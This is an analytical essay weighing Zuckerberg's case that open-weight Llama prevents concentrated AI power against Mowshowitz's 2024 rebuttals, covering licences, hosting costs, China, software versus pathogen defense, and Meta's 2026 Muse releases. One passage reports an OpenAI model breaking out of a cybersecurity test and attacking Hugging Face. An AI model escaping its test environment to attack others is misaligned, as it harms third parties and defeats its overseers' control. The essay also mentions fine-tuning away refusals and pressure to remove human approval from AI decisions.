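# Zvi Mowshowitz's replies to Zuckerberg's claim that open-weight Llama prevents concentrated AI power

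## What Zuckerberg claimed about open weights and power

Meta let anyone download and run Llama, its family of large language models, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their best models on servers they controlled. Mark Zuckerberg, who founded Facebook and heads Meta, gave several reasons for releasing Llama in 2024. One was that sharing the models stops power over AI from concentrating in a few companies or one hostile government. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, replied twice that year and thought the argument mostly wrong.

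On 18 April 2024 Meta released Llama 3 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), while a 405-billion-parameter version was still in training. Zuckerberg explained his thinking the same day to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an interview titled *Mark Zuckerberg*. On 23 July Meta released the 405B model as part of Llama 3.1, along with new 8B and 70B versions, and Zuckerberg published an open letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward".

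Mowshowitz wrote a long post after each release. The April post covered the interview and the two smaller models. The July post, *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, covered the 405B model, the letter and a second Zuckerberg interview, with the AI newsletter writer Rowan Cheung. Mowshowitz classed the new model as "4-level", roughly as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, and put it somewhat behind the best models OpenAI and Anthropic were selling that summer.

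### What Meta gave away

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model to get answers, which engineers call inference, and the developer can't monitor or stop them. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose, to remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights private, and customers send their questions to its servers or a partner's. The developer can then raise the price, turn a customer away or withdraw the model. Meta gave up those powers over every downloaded copy of Llama.

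Zuckerberg calls this "open source", a disputed label. Open-source software ordinarily gives the public its human-readable code and permission to use it more or less freely. Llama's users got the weights but not the training data, so they could run and modify the model but not rebuild it. Zuckerberg told Patel that the licence was very permissive "except that we have a limit for the largest companies", meaning that a cloud provider such as Microsoft or Amazon should share its revenue with Meta if it resold the model. The licence for the April models also barred users from training rival models with them. Mowshowitz corrected the label, writing that "Meta is an open weights AI company" that sensibly keeps plenty of its internal details secret. Reporters were still making the same distinction two years later, for example in TechCentral.ie's *Zuckerberg puts quest for superintelligence at centre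 of personal vision* (2026).

The wording matters because Zuckerberg bases part of his case on the security record of open-source software. Users of that software can read the code they run, but nobody can read a model's weights in the same way.

### The claim in April and in July

Zuckerberg made the claim in the April interview in reply to an objection from Patel, who had asked what use Meta's safety training was if anyone could fine-tune it away. Patel's example was a future model that could look at a Petri dish and explain why a smallpox sample had failed to grow. Zuckerberg agreed that some people in bad faith would try to strip out the protections, but said most people would use the model as it came.

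Zuckerberg then described what he called the flip side, that a concentration of AI has "the potential to be as dangerous as it being widespread". He thought it would be bad for one institution to have AI far more powerful than everyone else's, and he said he lost more sleep over "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI" than over an AI system doing something bad by itself. The actor might be an adversarial government or an untrustworthy company. He suggested that the best protection was good open-source AI that became the standard and gave everyone a more even playing field. So in April he was weighing the risk of concentration against the risk of wide release.

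About twenty-five minutes later in the conversation, Zuckerberg raised a different worry while explaining why Meta would spend billions on something it gave away. Apple and Google act as gatekeepers on mobile phones, and Apple had blocked features that Meta wanted to launch. He feared the same would happen in AI, with a handful of companies running closed models and "able to tell you what you can build". He did not want Meta to be in that position and thought other developers would not want to be either.

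In the July letter, Zuckerberg gave more prominence to the worry about companies. He promised, among other benefits, "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies", as quoted in LWN's *Zuckerberg*, a notice on a news site for Linux developers. Meta used nearly the same wording in its own announcement, writing that open models guard against "concentrating power in the hands of a small few", as quoted in Geek News Central's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues That 'Open Source AI' Is The Path Forward* (2024).

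Zuckerberg's letter also makes an argument about hostile actors, which Mowshowitz examined at some length. The letter separates unintentional harms from intentional ones, and divides the people who intend harm into individuals or small groups and states with massive resources. Zuckerberg argued that wide deployment would let defenders with more computing power keep small actors in check. He saw openness as America's advantage against hostile states, and said China would steal closed models anyway.

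### Two dangers under one name

Zuckerberg used "concentration" for two different things. One is supplier concentration, in which a few firms control access to capable AI and set its price and terms. The other is a decisive lead, in which one firm, state or AI system has AI so much stronger than everyone else's that the others cannot restrain it.

A concentrated market and a decisive lead can each exist without the other. Suppose three companies sell equally good closed models and nobody else has anything comparable. Customers have few choices, but no company has a decisive lead because each has two rivals that can match it. Now suppose good free models run on every laptop while one government secretly operates something far stronger. Developers have plenty of choice, but the government still has a decisive lead.

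Releasing weights can much more easily weaken the grip of a few suppliers than prevent one actor from gaining a decisive lead. A free model weakens that grip if it is good enough for dissatisfied customers to switch to, and for many purposes it can be a year behind the best. Preventing a decisive lead requires a model close to the strongest AI that anyone holds, including unannounced systems, and the people relying on it need the computing power to run it at scale. Evidence that Llama lowered prices or freed developers from OpenAI's terms is therefore evidence about supplier concentration, and is little help in judging whether Llama would protect anyone from an untrustworthy actor with much better AI.

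### The argument, premise by premise

Zuckerberg never laid out his case as a formal argument, so the steps below are a rough reconstruction from the interview and the letter. The section titles in brackets show where each step is tested.

1. Concentrated AI is dangerous, perhaps more dangerous than widespread AI. (For supplier concentration, see "Who gains when the weights are released"; for a decisive lead, see "Whether equal access to models makes power equal".)
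2. Open-weight models can match the best closed ones and become the standard. In July Zuckerberg told Cheung that the gap was no longer large and that AI would go the way of Linux, the free operating system. He admitted that he had expected this earlier and had been wrong. The standard he had in mind was Llama in particular. (See "Who gains when the weights are released".)
3. When everyone builds on the same standard, the field is more even, and nobody has AI far beyond what the rest can use. (See "Whether equal access to models makes power equal".)
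4. On an even field, actors check one another. Zuckerberg's model here was widely used open software, which gets hardened as more people find its faults and everyone receives the repairs. (See "Whether equal access to models makes power equal".)
5. So developers should release the weights of their models. (See "What follows from a release that cannot be undone".)

The conclusion does not quite follow from the four premises above it, because it also requires that people do less harm with freely available weights than concentration would have done. Zuckerberg made this comparison in April as a judgement, saying that an untrustworthy actor with very strong AI was "potentially a much bigger risk", but he did not estimate either harm. When Patel pressed him on how open models would stop someone with a bioweapon, he gave an example from computer security, then acknowledged that he did not know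 whether everything in the world worked like that.

The comparison could also vary by model. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen endangers other people far more than one that can draft phishing emails. An argument for releasing today's weights therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the next generation's, and in April Zuckerberg seemed to agree.

### A condition that dropped out

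Zuckerberg told Patel that nobody should be dogmatic about how to develop AI and that he had not committed to releasing everything Meta built. Meta would not release a model if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and it felt that releasing the model would be irresponsible. When Patel asked what kind of change he meant, Zuckerberg found it hard to answer in the abstract. He cared less about which bad behaviours a model showed than about which ones Meta would be unable to mitigate. Near the end, Patel suggested that Meta write down its limits in advance, as other labs had done. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risk, then said that Meta was focusing on the harms it could already see, such as fraud and incitement to violence.

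Zuckerberg also set a commercial condition. He said he would release even a model that cost ten billion dollars to train "as long as it's helping us", but he expected the financial calculation to get harder if the model itself became the product.

In July, Mowshowitz called Zuckerberg's letter and the Cheung interview a "sharp contrast overall to his previous statements". In April, Zuckerberg had sounded to him like a relative voice of reason who would open some models and perhaps not others. Mowshowitz wrote that open source had now become "the answer to everything", and he took Zuckerberg to be pledging to go ahead with every future release unless somebody prevented it. He also complained that the letter did not mention catastrophic risk or loss of control over AI, even to dismiss them.

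Zuckerberg's tone did change, but "pledging" may be too strong a word. He left the April condition out of a piece of advocacy, which is weaker than retracting it. Mowshowitz himself allowed for this, pointing out that someone who has just decided to release his largest model has little reason to sound doubtful until the day he holds something back.

By the end of July 2025, Zuckerberg was writing that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source", which was close to what he had told Patel fifteen months earlier. In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, Nolan (2025) read this as a sign that the company might scale back its releases.

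Zuckerberg repeated the claim about power after the hesitation. On 10 August 2026, Meta launched new open-weight models (Nolan 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*), and he published an accompanying 14-page essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He called it "inherently problematic" to think that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe. He instead proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety", a phrase quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. The newsletter Platformer criticised the essay much as Mowshowitz had criticised the letter, for treating the danger as someone else monopolising these systems and hardly considering the loss of control over them.

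### Where Mowshowitz started from

In 2024, Mowshowitz did not oppose open-weight models in general. In April he thought the 8B and 70B Llama models added almost nothing to existential risk, and he called releasing them a normal business decision. He put the chance that releasing the upcoming 405B model would be directly safe at more than 99% but less than 99.9%, compared with a world in which nobody ever released a model of that class. He thought Llama 4 would probably be fine too, but he was less confident.

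In July, after the 405B model came out, Mowshowitz wrote, "I am fine with this release". Leaving aside national security, he expected it to do more good than harm directly. But he feared that it would help America's rivals catch up, and thought this might be its largest effect. He was confident because of what people already knew about GPT-4-class models. Meta's safety tests did little to reassure him, since he doubted they would have caught a danger if there had been one.

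Mowshowitz objected to "the principle and precedent for the future". Zuckerberg had offered a choice between a world with open models and a world without any, and Mowshowitz replied that almost nobody was asking for a world without them. He thought the question was whether there should be some upper limit on how capable open models may be at a given time, or whether they should have to meet ordinary safety rules. He would have called the whole thing net good if Zuckerberg had affirmed a reasonable policy but set the limit higher than Mowshowitz would. In April he had doubted that the two of them disagreed much about which capabilities would make release unwise, and he took this as another reason for Zuckerberg to state the threshold.

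Mowshowitz's July reply to the argument about power dealt almost entirely with the part about a decisive lead. He responded to Zuckerberg's remark that the balance of power would be crucial by asking how defenders gain by giving up their advantage of having better tools than attackers. He did not address the sentence about a small number of companies. He came closest when discussing people who fear for their jobs, where he asked what a closed ecosystem was going to do to them and said there was "already a race to the bottom on price and speed". If he was right, the AI market in 2024 was much less concentrated than Zuckerberg's letter implied, though Mowshowitz did not press the point.

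## Who gains when the weights are released

In April 2024, while Meta was still training the largest Llama 3 model, Mowshowitz analyzed who would win and lose if the company released the model's weights. He remarked that people had hardly discussed such a release in public, although it was reasonably likely.

| Group | Effect | Mowshowitz's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies, non-state actors and other rivals of the United States | Largest gain | They could run and build on a model close to the best, and would ignore any demand for payment |
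| Businesses that can use the model free | Gain | They save money, though they still pay for inference |
| Science | Some gain | Lower costs and better tools, plus a large natural experiment in what people do with such a model |
| Users who want full control | Gain | They can run a GPT-4-class model without a provider's limits |
| OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic | Loss | They must compete with a strong model that costs only what it takes to run |
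| Smaller labs | Loss, perhaps a worse one | A free model could wipe out much of what they sell |
| Large Western firms that need a licence | Loss | They pay for what foreign competitors take free |
| The United States | Loss | Its rivals catch up |

Mowshowitz predicted the direction of these effects but said their sizes were very hard to know. He assumed nobody would yet be selling a model a full generation beyond GPT-4, and expected every effect to shrink as other labs moved ahead. When Meta released the 405B model in July, he thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both better, so the release fell towards the milder end of what he had imagined.

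China comes first on the list because Chinese companies could serve the model to their own customers and use it to help train something stronger. They would also benefit when a free product undercut the big American AI companies, a tactic Mowshowitz compared to predatory pricing.

### What the licence required

Mowshowitz expected Meta's licence to make things worse for American firms in particular. The Llama 3.1 licence is free for most users, but a company must ask for separate permission, which Meta can refuse, if its products and those of its affiliates together had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the release. A start-up that passes 700 million users a year later therefore keeps its rights to that version. The April licence had the same threshold, as does Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*.

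Mowshowitz argued that Meta could make an American company pay, while a foreign competitor could ignore the clause and dare Meta to enforce it. The text of the licence partly supports him. California law governs it, California courts have exclusive jurisdiction, and the penalty for a breach is that Meta may end the agreement, after which the user must delete the model. That is a much more serious threat to a company with offices in San Francisco than to one with no presence in the United States.

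The threshold of 700 million monthly users is too high, though, to have done the damage Mowshowitz described. He worried about American companies "across industries", and hardly any bank, carmaker or hospital group has that many users. The clause applies to a handful of technology companies, several of them Meta's direct competitors. On paper it also applies to Tencent, whose messaging service WeChat has more than a billion users. The licence doesn't set a price either. Zuckerberg told Patel that he didn't know how significant Meta's share of the cloud companies' revenue would be, and that Meta already had deals with basically all the major ones for Llama 2.

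Mowshowitz had a better case against the April licence's ban on training rival models. He feared that American companies would obey it while foreign ones would not. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a line-by-line comparison, shows that Meta dropped the ban in July. The new licence allows such training, provided any model distributed afterwards has "Llama" at the start of its name. Honest firms may still be the only ones to comply, but a naming rule restricts them much less than a ban.

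In his July post, Mowshowitz wrote that Meta's terms technically also banned most of the things closed providers forbid. This was true of fraud, malware and military work, which Meta's acceptable use policy ruled out. It was no longer true of training other models, which he expected to be the main use of the 405B model.

### Who could run the 405B model

The 405B model's weights take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, many times the memory of a consumer graphics card. Mowshowitz asked the 70B version how to set up the 405B model and got the incorrect answer that 16 gigabytes would be enough.

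Mowshowitz also quoted Alyssa Vance, who had laughed at Meta's claim that hosting the model yourself would cost half as much as calling GPT-4o. Vance thought this could be true for someone with millions of dollars of dedicated hardware, a full-time engineering team, software that Meta had barely announced, and dozens of simultaneous users at every hour of the year. The licence also excluded the largest technology companies.

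A customer who preferred to pay per request could use Claude or GPT-4o, which Mowshowitz thought were better anyway. That left a fairly short list of reasons to choose the 405B model:

- doing what OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit, which ranged from training other models and making adult content to causing real harm, or testing whether the model could cause it
- working with the base model, before Meta had fine-tuned it into an assistant
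- keeping data private
- avoiding dependence on a supplier
- acting on principle, or to learn

Mowshowitz guessed that most people would fine-tune the smaller models for actual use, and that the 405B model would mainly be used for evaluations, generating training data, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one). He concluded that the 405B model's effective purpose was "to help those behind in AI build AIs".

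Vance's calculation omits the companies that host open models. A host buys the hardware, runs the downloaded weights for many customers at once and charges each by use. Dozens of simultaneous users, which would be a lot for one business, are very few for a host. Zuckerberg had told Patel in April that all the major clouds already offered Llama 2 this way. Because any host can download the same weights, a customer who dislikes one host's price or rules can move to another without changing models.

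Mowshowitz asks why such a customer wouldn't just use Claude. That is a fair question about somebody who wants the best chatbot, but it is less persuasive for a business that wants a modified model, has been turned away by a closed provider, or would accept slightly worse answers for less money. Hosting does not meet every need on his list, since the customer's data still goes to another company. It is harder to say how much users saved in 2024, because Vance compared GPT-4o with self-hosting, not with a host's prices.

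Hardware has also become less of a barrier since then. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an 816-billion-parameter model that fits in the combined memory of two Apple desktop computers, each with up to 512 gigabytes. The model uses only 42 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), which makes desktops fast enough to run it.

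If hosting was as expensive as Mowshowitz thought in July, part of his April list should be cut. A Chinese technology company with its own data centre could use the 405B model fully, but a small criminal group mostly could not unless it rented computing power. Mowshowitz also doubted that spammers would bother with the largest version. So in 2024 non-state actors probably gained much less than states and companies did, though that gap shrinks each year as hardware gets cheaper.

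### What the list concedes to Zuckerberg

The four companies near the middle of Mowshowitz's table are much the same few firms that Zuckerberg worried would control AI. If a free model forces them to compete harder on price, open weights do reduce supplier concentration. Mowshowitz had in effect granted this three months before Zuckerberg's letter, when he complained that Meta was trying to push its rivals into a race to the bottom. Such a race hurts sellers but usually benefits their customers.

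A free Llama could take most of the smaller labs' business while OpenAI keeps its best customers with a better product. Users would then have many hosts to choose from, but fewer independent developers would be making models, and everyone who relied on open weights would be waiting for Meta's next release. Mowshowitz noted in July that Zuckerberg envisioned one particular open model, which everyone else would fine-tune and distil.

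Mowshowitz's main objection was about who gains the power that the leading labs lose. Zuckerberg expected it to go to developers. Mowshowitz agreed that some of it would, but argued that a company can't publish weights for developers without also giving them to the Chinese government and anyone with hostile intentions. The same release can make the American market more competitive and weaken America's position. In his letter, Zuckerberg cited the benefit to competition but denied that releasing the weights would weaken America.

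### Why Meta would give a model away

Zuckerberg was open about how Meta would benefit from releasing the weights. He wanted never to depend on another company's platform, and he told Patel he hoped for savings like those Meta had made on hardware. Meta had published its designs for servers, network switches and data centres through the Open Compute Project. Other companies adopted them, suppliers built around them, and prices fell as volumes rose, which Zuckerberg said had saved Meta billions of dollars. Meta was going to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI over time, or a hundred billion or more, and he reckoned that if outsiders found a way to run the models 10% more cheaply, Meta would save billions or tens of billions.

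Mowshowitz added motives that Zuckerberg had not stressed, including recruitment and harm to competitors such as Google. He also had little sympathy for Zuckerberg's complaints about Apple. Zuckerberg had spent more than four minutes of the July interview on features Apple had blocked. Mowshowitz asked two AI models to list those features and concluded that they were attempts to get around Apple's fees and its limits on collecting data.

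The savings explain why Zuckerberg was willing to release even a ten-billion-dollar model if this helped Meta. Patel had asked him to assume the model was completely safe, so the remaining condition was commercial. Zuckerberg explained that Meta published infrastructure but kept the code for products such as Instagram to itself. In 2024 he could treat Llama as infrastructure because Meta earned its money from advertising. Fortune (2025) quoted his 2024 statement that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for closed providers.

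In July Mowshowitz accused Zuckerberg of holding two conflicting views and asked, "Which is it?" Zuckerberg thought Meta could give Llama away because others would already have similarly strong models, but also that Meta had to build Llama at great cost to avoid getting stuck in someone else's ecosystem.

If the equally strong models are closed, Meta can need its own model and still lose little by publishing it. OpenAI might have a model as good as Llama but cut off Meta's access, so Meta would need its own as insurance. Its main competitors would already have something as good, so they would gain little from the release. The charge that these two claims conflict is much stronger if the equally strong models are open, because Meta could download one. Zuckerberg's reasoning doesn't support publishing a model that is clearly ahead of everyone else's, or one that Meta is trying to sell.

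### What Meta did in 2026

Meta's releases in 2026 followed those commercial conditions fairly closely. On 8 April it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept the weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a clean break with Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models. Version 1.1 was the first model Meta charged outside developers to use, at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, according to Cryptopolitan's *Meta offers its AI model for the first time, with a price*. Meta later heavily discounted version 1.2 for customers who let it train on their prompts and the model's replies.

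Meta began its return to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no user threshold. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the developer Willison (2026) welcomed the licence as an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old".

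Meta also promised in August to open the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks (Ars Technica, 2026, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*). On 12 October it launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*), and kept it closed. Three days later, about nine weeks after the promise, it released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open.

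Meta released Muse Spark Open under the Muse Model License, not the licence it used for Glimmer. The "limited commercial terms" let "many developers" use the model free. Meta didn't say in the announcement where free use ends, but some companies evidently need further permission, as with Llama.

Meta's Alexandr Wang attributed the split between the two models to security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta also had revenue at stake. Faridi (2026), in *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks*, connected Wonder to Meta's push for subscription income outside advertising. Zuckerberg expected the Muse agent to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). This is the situation he had described to Patel, in which giving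 the model away gets harder to justify as it becomes more of the product. Safety and revenue both favored keeping Wonder closed, so the decision doesn't show which mattered more.

Mowshowitz's predictions about Meta have a mixed record. He expected Meta to keep releasing models until somebody stopped it, but in April 2026 Meta held one back without being forced to. He guessed better when he asked how Meta would make money after giving the base model away, and suggested that selling finished products might make it more closed in practice. Businesses that had planned around the next Llama learned then that the supply of new open models depended on Meta's plans, although they kept every version they had already downloaded.

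### The Chinese lead in open weights

Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable *US* open-weight model, and the qualifier was necessary. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the strongest model with downloadable weights was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. Amazon's Ergo, by then the best American one, was about three months further behind. In August, Zuckerberg had blamed the American lag on US "restrictions" that he said benefit "foreign labs", according to Nolan.

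This looks like what Mowshowitz predicted when he put Chinese companies at the top of his list, but little evidence connects it to Llama. The most direct evidence is Zuckerberg's remark to Patel in April 2024 that companies around the world had built new models with the architecture of Llama 2's 70B model. He did not name the companies or say that any were Chinese. An architecture is also only a model's layout, which a lab can copy from a technical paper without using the weights.

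The licence requires models trained on Llama 3.1's outputs to have "Llama" at the start of their names. Kimi's name doesn't, but Mowshowitz expected Chinese companies to ignore the licence, so the name doesn't show whether Kimi was trained on those outputs.

Llama may not have made much difference. Mowshowitz quoted Arthur Breitman, who had no doubt that China could produce a model like Llama 3.1 unaided, because there had never been enough "secret sauce" to prevent it. Meta also went a year without releasing a model, as *Life After Llama* noted, and its next one, Muse Spark, had closed weights. Llama may have saved Chinese labs some time in 2024, but how much is unknown.

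China's lead in open models weakens one objection to Meta's more recent releases. In 2024 Mowshowitz could argue that publishing the 405B model gave China a model close to the best available. A Chinese lab that already has a stronger domestic open model gains much less from downloading Muse Spark Open.

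## Whether equal access to models makes power equal

Zuckerberg's case against a decisive lead depends on people with similar AI keeping one another in check. He offered Patel two pieces of evidence for this in April 2024, one from open-source software and one from Meta's fight against election interference.

Zuckerberg imagined someone travelling back a year or two with today's knowledge of security holes. That person could break into almost any system, and a very intelligent AI might have a similar advantage. His remedy was sharing security improvements, which he admired in open software, so that banks, hospitals and governments "get upgraded together pretty quickly".

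In the election example, governments with advanced technology try something new whenever Meta blocks a technique. Zuckerberg contrasted them with people who post hate speech, who "aren't getting better at being racist". Meta had fought misinformation by "building AI systems that are smarter than the adversarial ones", and he thought it was winning the arms race for now.

### Defending with better tools

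The election example counts against Zuckerberg's claim, as Mowshowitz pointed out in July. Meta can protect its networks because "it brings a massive advantage to the table", and it loses part of that advantage if it gives its opponents the same model. Mowshowitz asked why anyone would arm their opponents "other than a deeply strange sense of honor". Zuckerberg's answer to Patel about hacking has the same weakness. He said that an attacker with a weaker AI will succeed less often against a system protected by a stronger one. That is probably true, but it doesn't apply when both sides have equally strong AI.

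Mowshowitz had given a more specific reason in April. A platform can filter out hostile content only if judging content is easier than generating it, even though the attacker chooses where and how to strike. He suspected that in many places this stops being true once both sides have similar AI, and named email, internet search and social media as vulnerable.

Mowshowitz probably went too far in July when he wrote that Meta would ensure "you can never win that arms race". Meta can also see which accounts act together and delete them, which someone running an influence campaign with a downloaded Llama cannot do. Equal access to models removes one of Meta's advantages, but neither he nor Zuckerberg offered evidence of how much of Meta's success came from that advantage.

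Zuckerberg's main reply is that defenders will have more computing power. Mowshowitz asked why that should be decisive. In a hypothetical case, if a campaign spends a dollar of computing on each of 1,000 posts, a platform that receives a billion posts would have to spend a billion dollars to examine them all as carefully. In practice the platform would screen every post cheaply and then examine the suspicious ones closely, so more computing does help. But a defender with a far bigger total budget can still have less to spend on each post.

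By August 2026 Zuckerberg no longer based his argument on equality. In *The Future is for Everyone* he wrote that defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources", and that some would also have more advanced models. Mowshowitz had made a similar point in 2024. The remaining dispute was whether defenders can keep a large enough advantage while everyone else gets powerful models too.

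### Why Linux is a poor guide

Mowshowitz also objected to Zuckerberg's comparison with Linux. Someone who runs a Linux server wants it to be secure, and a secure server is usually safer for everyone else too. If it does fail, he argued, the failure "mostly blows up you in particular", and there is time to fix it and try again. He expected neither to be true of much more capable AI.

Someone who wants to defraud pensioners won't install a model update that makes refusals more reliable, however many researchers have examined it. Ordinary companies may also accept some danger to other people in return for a faster or cheaper product. Mowshowitz used this to criticize Zuckerberg's letter for dividing harms into accidents and deliberate attacks, because harm can also come from everyone following their own incentives.

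Mowshowitz granted that outside scrutiny is an advantage overall. The incentives around Linux are also imperfect, since criminals can take over a neglected server and use it to attack strangers. But the server's owner gains nothing from its being insecure, while a fraudster gains a great deal from an AI model without safeguards.

### Software and pathogens

Equal access to models has the best chance of working in software security. If an attacker and a software maintainer use the same model to search a program for flaws, the attacker needs to find an unrepaired flaw on a system worth attacking. The maintainer can search before releasing the program, and a single repair protects every customer who installs it. If the maintainer is quick and customers update, the program should get safer. But hospital equipment whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates will get less safe.

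In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. Zuckerberg writes in his essay that companies handling such incidents, including Hugging Face, relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities. Mowshowitz's 2024 posts hardly consider that an attack may come from inside a closed lab and that the defender may need a model it can run without anyone's permission, and on this point the incident supports Zuckerberg.

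Even so, Zuckerberg wanted defenders to have a head start in the near term, which would make access temporarily unequal. He proposed that labs give the government partly trained versions of new models so that engineers could repair critical systems before the public got access.

Defenders against a biological weapon have no equivalent of a software patch. Someone who has designed a pathogen needs to succeed only once, while the people trying to stop an outbreak have to notice it, identify the organism, design, test and manufacture a vaccine, and persuade people to take it. AI might shorten vaccine design to days, but trials and manufacturing would still take time. After admitting to Patel that computer security might be a poor guide here, Zuckerberg suggested leaving certain knowledge out of a model's training. He added that a bad actor could be a risk if nobody had another AI to balance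 them, but didn't explain how the other AI would stop the pathogen.

In his July post, Mowshowitz made the general point that some malicious uses have no clear defender, whereas Meta defends its own network. He discussed the contrast again in August 2026 in *Pick Your Poison*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. He said hackers tend to attack weak targets first and work upwards, which gives some warning, while a pathogen either can sustain a pandemic or can't. His personal guess was a roughly 5% chance of a serious biological incident in the next twelve months.

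Zuckerberg asks for humility about this risk because it has few precedents. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem. But for most of those decades very few people had the skill, and the worry is that AI will give it to many more. His other suggestion, controlling the physical materials, is more convincing. It would work even if defenders had no better AI than attackers, though it depends on a government that can keep dangerous materials from the public.

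### What published weights leave in place

If everyone had the same weights, some people would still be much more powerful than others. Meta would still have its users, and a rival couldn't get a billion people's friends and message histories by downloading Llama. Mowshowitz guessed in July that after giving the model away, Meta would make money by "claiming ownership of your social media, your data and your relationships", although he wasn't sure how that would work.

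PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the 2026 essay and none of "advertising", "Facebook" or "Instagram". Facebook and Instagram produced the overwhelming majority of Meta's $59.36 billion in quarterly advertising revenue. The essay promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see what people tell their AI agents. That would limit what Meta learns from the agents, but Meta would still have its existing network.

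Mowshowitz's point about everyone building on Llama also matters here, because a flaw or bias in a single base model could spread to thousands of products. This worry is weaker now, because by late 2026 people could choose among strong open models from several companies in China and the United States. Zuckerberg's essay now calls for several leading labs whose models have different values.

His deeper objection was that competition pushes people to hand decisions to AIs, even when everyone has the same models. Suppose two trading firms use the same AI agents. One requires a person to approve each deal, while the other lets its agents close deals on their own in seconds. The first firm must drop the approvals or lose business, and so must any other firm that requires them. No one has seized power, but people are making fewer of the decisions. In July Mowshowitz described people under constant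 pressure to give their AIs authority while "removing humans from loops", and on the podcast he extended this to whole societies in which humans can no longer compete.

This objection applies to any wide access, since OpenAI can sell the same agents to both firms without publishing weights. Open weights matter because they make it harder to impose the same limit on everyone. A few providers could all require human approval for certain actions, but anyone running their own copy could remove that requirement. Mowshowitz thought that enforcing it would then mean monitoring computers everywhere.

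In the 2024 interview, Patel asked what would happen if a country with plenty of computing power, such as Kuwait or the United Arab Emirates, used an open Llama to make something much smarter. Zuckerberg agreed that this could happen to some extent, but thought the model's architecture would limit how far they got before the next generation. Even without any improvement, a government that can run a million copies of a model can do far more with it than a company that can run a hundred. In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg plans to offer a free service and auction extra computing to people who want more, so everyone would have access to the same intelligence but the rich could buy more of it.

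The other advantage is having a stronger, unreleased model. Mowshowitz and Zuckerberg are closer on this point than they were in 2024. Zuckerberg writes in his essay that the most dangerous scenario for control over AI would be leading labs "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". On the podcast, Mowshowitz said that internal models were "kind of what we're scared of the most right now", because labs can use them to automate AI research.

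### What a gap of a few months means

Sebastian Raschka's December 2026 comparison of Artificial Analysis benchmark scores put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a longer gap but looked only at cybersecurity. Because the two figures measure different abilities, they don't show that the gap narrowed between October and December. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that labs haven't released.

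If the concern is supplier concentration, a three-month lag between open and closed models is short. A business that has a dispute with a closed provider in December can switch to an open model about as good as the best it could have bought in September. Mowshowitz unintentionally strengthened this point on the Cognitive Revolution podcast when he argued that using models three months behind the best would make very little difference to most people. He was defending a slower pace of development, but his argument also implies that open models are a credible alternative for most customers.

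Whether three months could give someone a decisive lead depends on how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz worried about labs producing a new model every month, then every week. A three-month gap would be three generations at the monthly pace and about thirteen at the weekly pace. Zuckerberg himself calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable" in his essay.

Secrecy could widen the gap. Mowshowitz considered what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic held back every model for six months. Developers of open models learn a lot from public releases, partly by distilling them, so he expected open models to remain about six months behind those releases, and therefore about a year behind what the labs were using internally. Customers choosing between public products would hardly notice, but anyone counting on open models to restrain those labs would be much worse off.

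### Zuckerberg's case in 2026

Zuckerberg's fullest answer to the problem of power is in the August 2026 essay. He argues that no single superintelligence can be good for everyone, because people's values conflict and any system must favour some over others. He also objects to an extreme concentration of power because trusting an enlightened absolute power has not worked out well. So he would give each person a superintelligent agent that pursues their goals, and let people and institutions check one another as they do in a democracy.

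In one of his thought experiments, a person who alone had a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. This is plausible for a court, where both sides know about the dispute and a judge enforces rules. The analogy is much less helpful for thinking about an attack with a pathogen, because the victims may not know they have an opponent until they are ill.

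The equal access the essay describes also relies only partly on open weights. Meta would offer free AI agents to billions of people and resume releasing "some" open models. Most people would therefore depend on a service that Meta runs and can change, so AI use would spread widely while one company kept a lot of control.

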